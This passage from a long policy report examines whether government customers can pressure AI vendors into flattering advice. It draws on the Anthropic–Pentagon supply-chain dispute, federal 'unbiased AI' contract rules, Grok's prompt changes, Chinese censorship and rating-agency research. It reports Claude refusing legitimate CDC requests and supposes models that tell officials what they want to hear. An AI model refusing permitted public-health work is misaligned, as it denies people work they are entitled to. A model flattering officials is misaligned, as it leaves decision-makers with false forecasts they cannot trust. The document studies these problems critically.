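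Michael also pointed to two incidents. In the first, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company did not object to the operation. In the second, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic's answer was that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, which the company then helped to adapt.

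The government also said it had to trust whoever trained its models. Nobody can fully inspect a large language model, so a new version could contain changes that testing might miss. The department feared that Anthropic might secretly build in its own moral and political judgements, and the company's public criticism had made officials trust it less. Lin replied that other vendors could also tamper with their products, and that the government had no evidence that Anthropic planned to.

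Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael gave a simpler version of the argument on CNBC on 20 November. He said the department's suppliers make weapons, so an AI company whose terms rule out weapons development is a risk to them. He was describing much wider restrictions than the two in the court record, but his point would apply to narrower ones too, because an army can't safely rely on a supplier that might withhold something essential, even if the supplier means no harm.

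### The bans

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that already relied on it, such as the department, had six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies had begun removing Claude.

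A supply chain risk usually means a danger that somebody will tamper with a product before or after it reaches the buyer. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems if "an adversary may sabotage" them. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of a 2018 law on federal supply chain security (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

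The only analysis for the section 3252 designation was a four-page memo that Michael finished three days after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. It challenged the February orders and the section 3252 designation before Lin, in a federal trial court in San Francisco. It challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

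| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | Suspended the government's actions on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
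| Does the statute require a risk of malicious action? | Yes | No |

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could then defend itself by proving it would have done the same anyway. Lin found plenty of evidence of retaliation in the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael's memo cited the company's growing hostility in the press as a reason for raising its risk level. The two restrictions had also been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk.

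The government said it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. It also pointed out that it had kept negotiating, which would be odd if it only wanted to punish criticism. Lin thought the opposite, because the emails suggested to her that the department was ready to make a deal quietly once it had made a public example of the company.

She also found that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had insisted openly on its terms. The department had broken its own procedures too. Hegseth hadn't explained why a milder measure would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than from the department's intelligence chief, as the rules required.

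The D.C. Circuit judged much the same events differently. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found "ample support" for the department's decision. They noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, not because the company favoured more AI regulation.

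According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it was enough for the majority that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. The majority didn't require any sign of malice. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the company fitted the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

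The statutes differ, and the judges also differed in how willing they were to question the government's account. Lin accepted that courts should defer to officials on national security, but found no reasoned security judgement to defer to. The majority in Washington held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the job of the President and the defence secretary.

Anthropic's win in August didn't end its exclusion from military work, because the section 4713 designation remained in force. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic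 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Declining to buy and punishing

Lin wrote in her March ruling that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, Bloomberg Government reported. Anthropic's lawyer made the same point to the D.C. Circuit in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Neither of Lin's rulings required the department to keep buying from Anthropic.

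When a government declines to buy from a company, the company loses only what the government would have paid. The government punishes the company when it uses powers that ordinary customers lack to take away the company's business with others. Hegseth's order of 27 February did this. As written, it would have stopped a defence contractor from using Claude to write advertisements for a civilian product. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such an order.

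Before any court could examine the order, it had led more than a hundred business customers to tell Anthropic they had doubts about working with the company. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The distinction is harder to apply to military work. If the department only stopped buying Claude directly, it might still receive Claude inside another company's planning software. Government lawyers argued that ordinary purchasing powers couldn't deal with this. Lin replied that Michael's memo had never mentioned the problem, and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. Still, a department that refuses software containing Claude is arguably just choosing what to buy.

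The D.C. Circuit seems to have viewed the section 4713 designation partly in that way. In April, it refused to suspend the designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but objected that a suspension would force the government to keep dealing with an "unwanted vendor", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

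Other vendors could lose much more by refusing if the department takes further measures against them than if it only buys elsewhere. If the department had simply bought from another company, Anthropic would have lost at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions. Assuming a loss of $2 billion, a 10% chance of such treatment adds $200 million to the expected cost of refusing, twice the annual value of the agreement.

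### What other vendors accepted and said

Hegseth's January order applied to all AI vendors, so companies that have signed contracts with the department since then have presumably accepted "any lawful use" unless the department exempted them. The court order doesn't set out the terms that OpenAI, Google or xAI agreed to. OpenAI's deal, announced within hours of the ban, apparently included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater" in a message to his staff, though as a competitor he wasn't a neutral judge. If the safety layer works, a vendor can accept the department's clause and still keep some technical limits on its model.

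Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. They may have thought the clause reasonable, or they may have shared the concerns but decided that objecting would do them too much harm.

Some people in the industry objected publicly. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a brief to the D.C. Circuit, but signed in their personal capacities. Four technology trade associations filed another brief together. A company takes less risk by objecting through its association than in its own name, because officials can't easily single it out.

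Trade associations also told Lin's court that their members feared the government would treat them similarly without making any formal findings. Thirty-eight employees at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about how people could misuse the technology. Both groups wanted Anthropic to win, but many contractors would reasonably share their fear.

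Lawyers' advice to contractors changed with the court rulings. After the August decision, National Law Review told contractors that the law can protect public statements about the safety of their products, even during a contract dispute. It also advised them to keep their correspondence with officials, because emails had helped Anthropic prove retaliation. Mondaq said the designation was no longer in effect and contractors could consider using Claude again. Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. By November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer was warning that contractors who relied on Anthropic's models faced legal risk and disruption.

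CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. Anthropic went further when it asked for a rehearing, saying the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

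The lawyers explained what contractors are allowed to say but didn't measure whether contractors were saying less. Legal protection might do little to reassure a cautious executive. Anthropic waited more than five months for its August ruling and still couldn't sell to the military afterwards. Meanwhile, Mondaq reports, contractors had certified that they didn't use Claude, removed it from work such as drafting proposals and reviewing documents, and rebuilt their internal tools around other models. Some may never go back to Claude, whatever the courts decide.

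### From a contract dispute to advice

The case shows that refusing a government can be expensive and that at least one company was willing to do it anyway. But Anthropic was better placed to refuse than most. It could raise money easily, and its stock market listing in November brought in $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government also wanted its technology. Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to supply it, and after the ban the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. A small reseller might have neither easy access to money nor technology the government wants.

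The dispute was about terms of use and public criticism, and nobody complained that Claude had given unwelcome advice to a general. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the argument over restrictions, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. The department feared that a model might disobey it, and a model that agreed too readily with its officials would not have raised that fear.

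To conclude that the case makes vendors' advice more flattering, we would have to assume four more things. Managers at other companies would have to decide that the government punishes any vendor that displeases it, not just one that refuses its terms or criticises it in public. They would have to expect officials to notice candid answers and blame the company for them. They would then have to make their models more agreeable, and the change would have to affect answers to questions such as what the minister's rail line will cost. If each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four would be about 6%. The true chances are unknown, and could be much higher at a company that depends on government work.

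The CDC incident is the closest example of how such a change could happen. The agency found that Claude wouldn't do something it needed, and Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. That was good service, because refusing a public health agency's legitimate requests isn't candour. But it means that a government customer can change how a model behaves for it by complaining, and a minister's office could complain in the same way that the model was too negative about the railway.

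Government testing gives officials another chance to influence a model. Before the department approves each new version of Claude, it tests the model on prompts that resemble its real work, and Anthropic responds to the feedback. If testers marked the model down for pessimistic forecasts, the company would find out from the feedback, even if its sales staff never reported it. The court order contains no sign that testers have done this.

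We also can't infer from this case how often vendors give in. The public heard about Anthropic because it refused, and a company that accepts everything gives nobody a reason to sue. We would see one public refusal whether one other vendor had agreed to such a demand or 49 had. Even Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions before the dispute over the last two. If it had given those up as well, there would have been no court record of what it conceded.

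Concessions on advice would be even harder to find, because they wouldn't have to appear in any contract. Researchers could compare a vendor's government and commercial models from before and after February 2026 to check whether the government versions had become more likely to give the answer a user hints at. This would require access to models that vendors and agencies rarely let outsiders test.

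Counting later disputes also wouldn't show whether Anthropic's treatment deterred other vendors. If none of them publicly refuses the department over the next few years, they may find its terms acceptable, or they may fear being treated the same way.

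## Can a government buyer shape what the model says?

The US government has started writing rules into its contracts about what a model may say. These are more relevant to advice than Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was about what the customer could do with Claude. The rules began with an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025.

### The order and the memorandum

US Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

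*Truth-seeking* means a model must answer truthfully when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

*Ideological neutrality* means a model must not slant its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

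One complaint in the order is that an image model changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and America's founders. Those pictures were wrong, so correcting them would serve both accuracy and neutrality. But the order's definition of DEI also covers the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers disagree about both concepts, and an accurate summary of research on hiring would probably have to mention them.

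The order left the details to the White House Office of Management and Budget, which issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December. The memorandum repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". It bans no particular model and mainly requires disclosure, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out.

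Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. For riskier uses, an agency can also ask for system prompts, the results of political bias tests, and details of any changes a reseller has made. It should avoid demanding the model's parameters.

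Agencies also had until 11 March 2026 to set up their own process for staff to report violations. The memorandum directs them to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, a vendor that fails to fix the problem within a reasonable period must also pay for the removal of its model.

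Agencies should add these terms to existing contracts, where practicable, before using any option to extend. A vendor hoping for renewal may therefore have to accept the rules on content just when it most wants to please the customer.

The requirements don't apply to national security systems, broadly those used for intelligence and military operations, although the memorandum encourages agencies to follow them there. A question about moving a brigade to the border could easily fall outside the requirements. The memorandum expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the budget director extends it, while the order has no end date.

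### How agencies have applied them

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting staff dated 8 May, contains a full contract clause. It defines neutrality more even-handedly than the order does, as not systematically favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. Vendors must test for bias, using *prompt pairs* where feasible. These are requests that differ only in a detail, such as the party they mention. The housing department, HUD, has five clauses of its own for AI contracts, including one on ongoing testing.

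The Pentagon issued template contract language for its rules on unbiased LLMs on 20 October. A vendor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an answer may break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, and parts of the department may adapt the wording to each purchase. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) notes that press coverage leaves it unclear how the guidance treats national security systems.

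The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, revised its AI contract clause twice. The first draft, released in March, let the government test a model against its own benchmarks without disclosing them (GSA, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). The June draft eased the procedural requirements on vendors (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026) but was stricter on neutrality. Vendors now had to "ensure" compliance, whereas the March draft had required only "commercial efforts" (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, dropped most of the neutrality language (FedScoop, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

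| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Ensure that the model follows both | "Reasonable efforts" to make it accurate and objective |
| DEI | Named as a dogma | Not named | Not named |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs | Capped, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | At most 25% of the order's value |

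*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the June draft, including to its unbiased AI principles. Palantir asked the GSA to withdraw the rule. So large vendors were still willing to criticise a government customer in their own names months after the ban on Anthropic, and the customer made some concessions. They were disputing contract terms, though, which is easier to do openly than defending a model's answer that has annoyed a cabinet secretary.

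No agency appears to have publicly used these principles to end a contract or uphold a complaint about a model's answer. Trump ended Anthropic's contracts, but over limits on military use, as The American Conservative's *Trump Terminates Federal Contracts With Anthropic* reported. There may be complaints that outsiders can't see, since the memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish them.

### A duty to be truthful, judged by the customer

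The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as a way to make sure models put truthfulness first. On this reading, the rules should discourage flattery. Suppose the minister's vendor had signed a contract with these rules, and its model estimated 4 billion because she had mentioned that figure, when the evidence pointed to 10 billion. That answer would be neither truthful nor open about uncertainty. Her successor could accuse the vendor of breaking the contract without showing that anyone meant to flatter the minister.

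If the ministry had asked for the system prompt, he could check whether it included an instruction to support the user's plans. He could also test for flattery with pairs of prompts that differ only in the hint about the cost. Neither the order nor the memorandum mentions flattery, and the memorandum suggests prompt pairs only for political topics, so a ministry would have to think of this use itself.

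The neutrality principle offers less protection because it exempts judgements the user has prompted, so a model may argue one side of a political question if the minister asks it to. The truth-seeking principle still applies when she wants facts or analysis, but a vendor could say that a request to "set out the case" for the eastern line is a request for advocacy.

Critics worry about the government applying the rules itself, since it also writes the standard, runs the tests, receives the complaints and pays the bill. An official who must decide whether a disputed answer is truthful or ideological may, like the boss in the yes-man model, have only his own opinion to compare it with. Vendors also know what the head of the government thinks. When Trump signed the order, he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to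 bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The GSA's final clause answers some of this criticism by keeping the duty to be accurate and dropping the ban on ideological judgements. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, welcomed the change with "Hallelujah" in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, and said it reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause doesn't define. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that officials could apply the phrase to content they dislike and refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new version left less room for political abuse, but that an official could still try to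 "force the hand of a vendor".

The government also no longer has to wait for a performance problem before suspending a model, so a vendor that has met every duty in the clause can still lose the work. That makes sense as a safety measure, because a model can misbehave in ways nobody anticipated. It also means a vendor can't rely on accurate answers to keep a displeased customer.

Which reading fits better depends largely on the question put to the model. Once the ministry has counted housing applications, an official will struggle to call an accurate forecast of them ideological. But he can dispute the definition, the data and the choice of comparison behind a model's finding that a policy has widened inequality, and the contract won't settle the argument.

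### A complaint about an accurate answer

Suppose a senior official at the Department of Energy wants to keep an old coal plant open. He asks an AI adviser how this would affect electricity bills, and it estimates that they would rise by 3%. The estimate is sound, but he reports it as biased against coal.

The memorandum requires the department to have a process for such reports and the vendor to have a way of receiving them. It doesn't specify who should examine a report, how quickly, or what evidence the examiner needs. It also doesn't bar the official whose plan is at stake from helping to judge the answer. A report alone doesn't establish a violation, and the memorandum doesn't require the vendor to change its model because one person complained.

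The department's own clause adds more steps. The vendor must sort and address the reports it receives, which it could do here by sending the official the sources behind the 3%. It has to correct the model only if the government identifies "material instances of systematic bias", and one answer about one plant is hardly systematic. The department could test for systematic bias by asking the same question about an old gas plant and an old nuclear plant with similar costs. If the answers about all three plants are equally blunt, the model isn't treating coal differently. The clause allows this test but doesn't require it before the department acts.

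If the department "reasonably determines" that the vendor has materially broken the clause, it can send a written notice. The vendor must then submit and carry out an acceptable correction plan at its own expense. If the vendor doesn't, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or terminate the contract. The performance record may worry a vendor more than the lost payment, because other agencies can consult it when choosing suppliers.

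The vendor has a decent defence. The contract requires factual answers, its answer was factual, and it can argue over the word "reasonably". But if defending the estimate would cost $200,000 in lawyers and staff time, and instructing the model not to volunteer criticism of department policy would cost $10,000, the vendor saves $190,000 by giving way, even if it is sure to win. A reseller that can't retrain the model may be especially tempted to add the instruction.

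Complaints alone can push the vendor towards flattery, even if the department never sends a notice. Suppose officials receive 1,000 answers, half welcome and half unwelcome, and 10% of each half are wrong. The officials can't tell which are wrong. They report 20% of the unwelcome answers and 2% of the welcome ones.

- The vendor receives 100 reports about unwelcome answers, and 90 of those answers were accurate.
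- It receives 10 reports about welcome answers, and only one of those answers was wrong.
- The other 49 answers that were both welcome and wrong go unreported.

A vendor that softened its model every time someone complained about an unwelcome answer would mostly make accurate answers worse. The officials in this example looked harder at answers they didn't like, as most people do, without lying or abusing the process.

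An agency could correct much of this by having someone other than the complaining official check the facts and reviewing a random sample of the answers nobody complained about. The memorandum allows both steps.

The GSA's clause blocks another way that officials' complaints could make a model more flattering. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that vendors may not use government data to train or improve their models unless the contract expressly allows it. Somebody at the vendor would therefore have to read an official's complaint and decide to act on it.

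### Grok and the wishes of an owner

These rules can shape advice only if vendors can change a model's political answers when they want to. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, shows how quickly a company can try to do this. The pressure came from inside the company, and no government customer is known to have asked for the changes.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. The company blamed another unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing its prompts.

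The changes that summer followed Musk's own complaints that Grok relied too much on mainstream media. In early July xAI instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. xAI apologised and deleted the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

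The New York Times, in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions. By 11 July, its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk objected and promised to fix the answer in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates, a subject he often raises.

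So a vendor can change a particular answer overnight, but it has much less control over what else changes. This makes the method risky for a company that wants to please a government discreetly, because the model might give the agreeable answer about coal but also make other remarks that neither side wanted.

Grok has also been a small test of the government's commitment to neutrality. In August 2025 the consumer group Public Citizen and other organisations asked the budget office to bar Grok from federal use, arguing that it failed the order's own principles. The next month the GSA agreed to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents per agency. The agreement gives critics some reason to doubt that officials will apply the principles as strictly to a model whose slant they don't mind, though it doesn't show that anyone ignored a binding rule, because the budget office had not yet issued its memorandum.

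### Chinese models and the demands of a regulator

Chinese companies shape their models' political answers because the state requires it of every company that offers a chatbot to the public. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from 2024, companies must build a bank of questions that a model should refuse. When tested, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of those questions and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

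In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, repeating the questions many times because answers vary. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and contain more errors.

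A model trained on Chinese text might avoid these subjects simply because censors had removed them from the Chinese internet, so Pan and Xu also asked their questions in English. The Chinese models still censored more than the American ones. This suggests that the companies' choices account for part of the difference, though the comparison can't fully separate those choices from the effect of the training data.

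A model that fluently repeats the official position is more worrying for advice than one that refuses to answer, because refusals are easy to notice. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models used for comparison. The figure deserves some caution because the evaluator works for a rival government, which also decided which narratives counted as misleading, but Pan and Xu's results point the same way.

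A regulator can demand more than a customer can. A Chinese company that ignores the rules can't legally offer its chatbot to the public. An American vendor that refuses a contract clause can still sell to everyone else, unless the government goes beyond ordinary purchasing, as it did with Anthropic. Chinese companies also know fairly well which subjects they must handle carefully, and the list changes slowly enough for them to train their models to follow it. A vendor that wanted its model to agree with an American administration would have to keep up with officials' changing opinions on coal plants and railways, and might have to undo that training after the next election.

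Disclosure would help an agency detect some of these changes. The memorandum lets an agency ask for system prompts, where a reader could spot an instruction like Grok's, and ask vendors to disclose changes they made to satisfy a foreign government. The memorandum doesn't cover changes made to please the US government. Changes made in training are harder to see, and an agency would have to find them by testing the model's answers.

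Neither case shows that political pressure has distorted a practical forecast. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings might still give a Chinese official an unbiased estimate of what a dam will cost. Researchers could test this by asking Chinese and foreign models to forecast figures that Beijing has set targets for, such as next year's economic growth, and comparing the forecasts with what happened.

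## Rating agencies, auditors and ways to pay for candid advice

An AI vendor that sells a minister advice on her own railway is in much the same position as a credit rating agency or an auditor, because each depends on income from a customer who would like a favourable answer. This is the *client-pays conflict*, the conflict of interest that arises when a client chooses and pays its own judge or adviser. Rating agencies and auditors have worked under it for decades, and researchers have compared their judgements with independent measurements and later events. Nobody seems to have done this yet for AI advice to governments, so research on rating agencies and auditors provides some of the best evidence on whether a company will make its judgements more favourable to keep a customer.

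### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D. Agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share, they began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, as Becker and Milbourn recount in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011). An issuer wants a high rating, accurate or not, because lenders charge less interest to highly rated borrowers.

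Moody's switched to charging bond issuers four years before Standard & Poor's (S&P) did. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap to isolate the effect of who pays, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them in July 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

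In their 2011 summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. That cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had a greater need for a good rating, such as those with weaker credit. The issuers paid S&P as a firm and presumably had no say in which of its analysts got promoted. So a client's money can affect a firm's judgements even if the client has no direct control over the people who make them.

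Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, gives a more favourable explanation for higher ratings. An issuer that pays an agency may also share private information with it, so the higher rating could be better informed. Bonsall found that default predictions by agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely relative to those by agencies paid by investors, and that the issuer-paid agencies' more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits.

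Both explanations could be partly right, since an agency can learn more from a client and still favour it slightly. A ministry that works closely with its vendor might likewise get better-informed but slightly biased advice, because the vendor would better understand both the railway and what the ministry hoped to hear.

The pressure seems to grow with the money at stake. According to the Review of Finance's summary of one of its papers, rating agencies were most optimistic about whichever asset class was earning them the most at the time. In 2005, complex products built from loans brought in about 2.5 times as much rating revenue as corporate bonds, but by 2009 corporate bonds brought in more. If AI vendors respond the same way, resellers that depend on governments will slant their advice more than large companies do.

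### When a third agency grew

Moody's and S&P dominated the bond rating business until Fitch, a much smaller agency, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how the accuracy of Moody's and S&P's ratings changed across industries. Where the two agencies faced more competition, their ratings became less accurate on all three measures.

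- Ratings from S&P and Moody's rose. For a typical increase in Fitch's share, about one company in five moved up one step on the scale (from A- to A, for example). In a stricter comparison that followed the same companies over time, it was about one in nine.
- Their ratings matched the market prices of bonds less closely.
- S&P's ratings became worse at predicting default. In one test, companies with low, "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with higher ratings when Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely when it had a large one.

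Becker and Milbourn also checked whether Fitch had simply grown in industries where default was hard to predict. This seems unlikely, because companies' accounts predicted default as well in the industries where Fitch grew as they did elsewhere. Ratings rose more for companies with more debt, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

Competition may have weakened rating agencies' reason to protect their reputations. Suppose an agency expects $40 million in future profits if investors continue to trust it, and one inflated rating has a 5% chance of destroying that trust. The expected loss is $2 million, so the agency should refuse an issuer who offers it $1.5 million of extra business for a better rating. If a new rival halves the agency's future profits, the expected loss falls to $1 million and the agency gains by agreeing. Issuers choose who rates them, so a rival also gives dissatisfied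 issuers somewhere else to go, and agencies may end up competing to give lenient ratings.

Other studies disagree about how common this is. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined Fitch's growth and found no relation between its market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for differences that stay constant, so the dispute is probably about how industries changed during those years. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined governments' ratings from 2000 to 2016 and found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did.

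Competition may also work better when customers soon learn who was right. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition improved the forecasts of stock analysts, who make short-term predictions and are paid indirectly by the investors who use their forecasts. Many corporate bonds don't mature until ten or twenty years after their first rating. Advice about the minister's railway, like a bond rating, would take much longer to test than a stock forecast.

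### The Gujarat experiment

The clearest evidence that changing how assessors are paid can make them more honest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit an audit every year. An audit firm visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

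The system had sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

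For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly put about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions under new rules for two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
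| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors had been told to expect | For a random 20% of readings |
| Extra pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Independent engineering colleges did the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the experiment, they also made unannounced visits to plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings in audits under the old rules falsely showed that a plant had met the standard.

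The new rules reduced false reports of this kind by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come only from better auditors joining the new system. A firm's honesty depended a good deal on who paid it and who checked its work.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports a 28% reduction. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extreme readings at plants under the old rules also increase the estimated average reduction. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the highest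 1% of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

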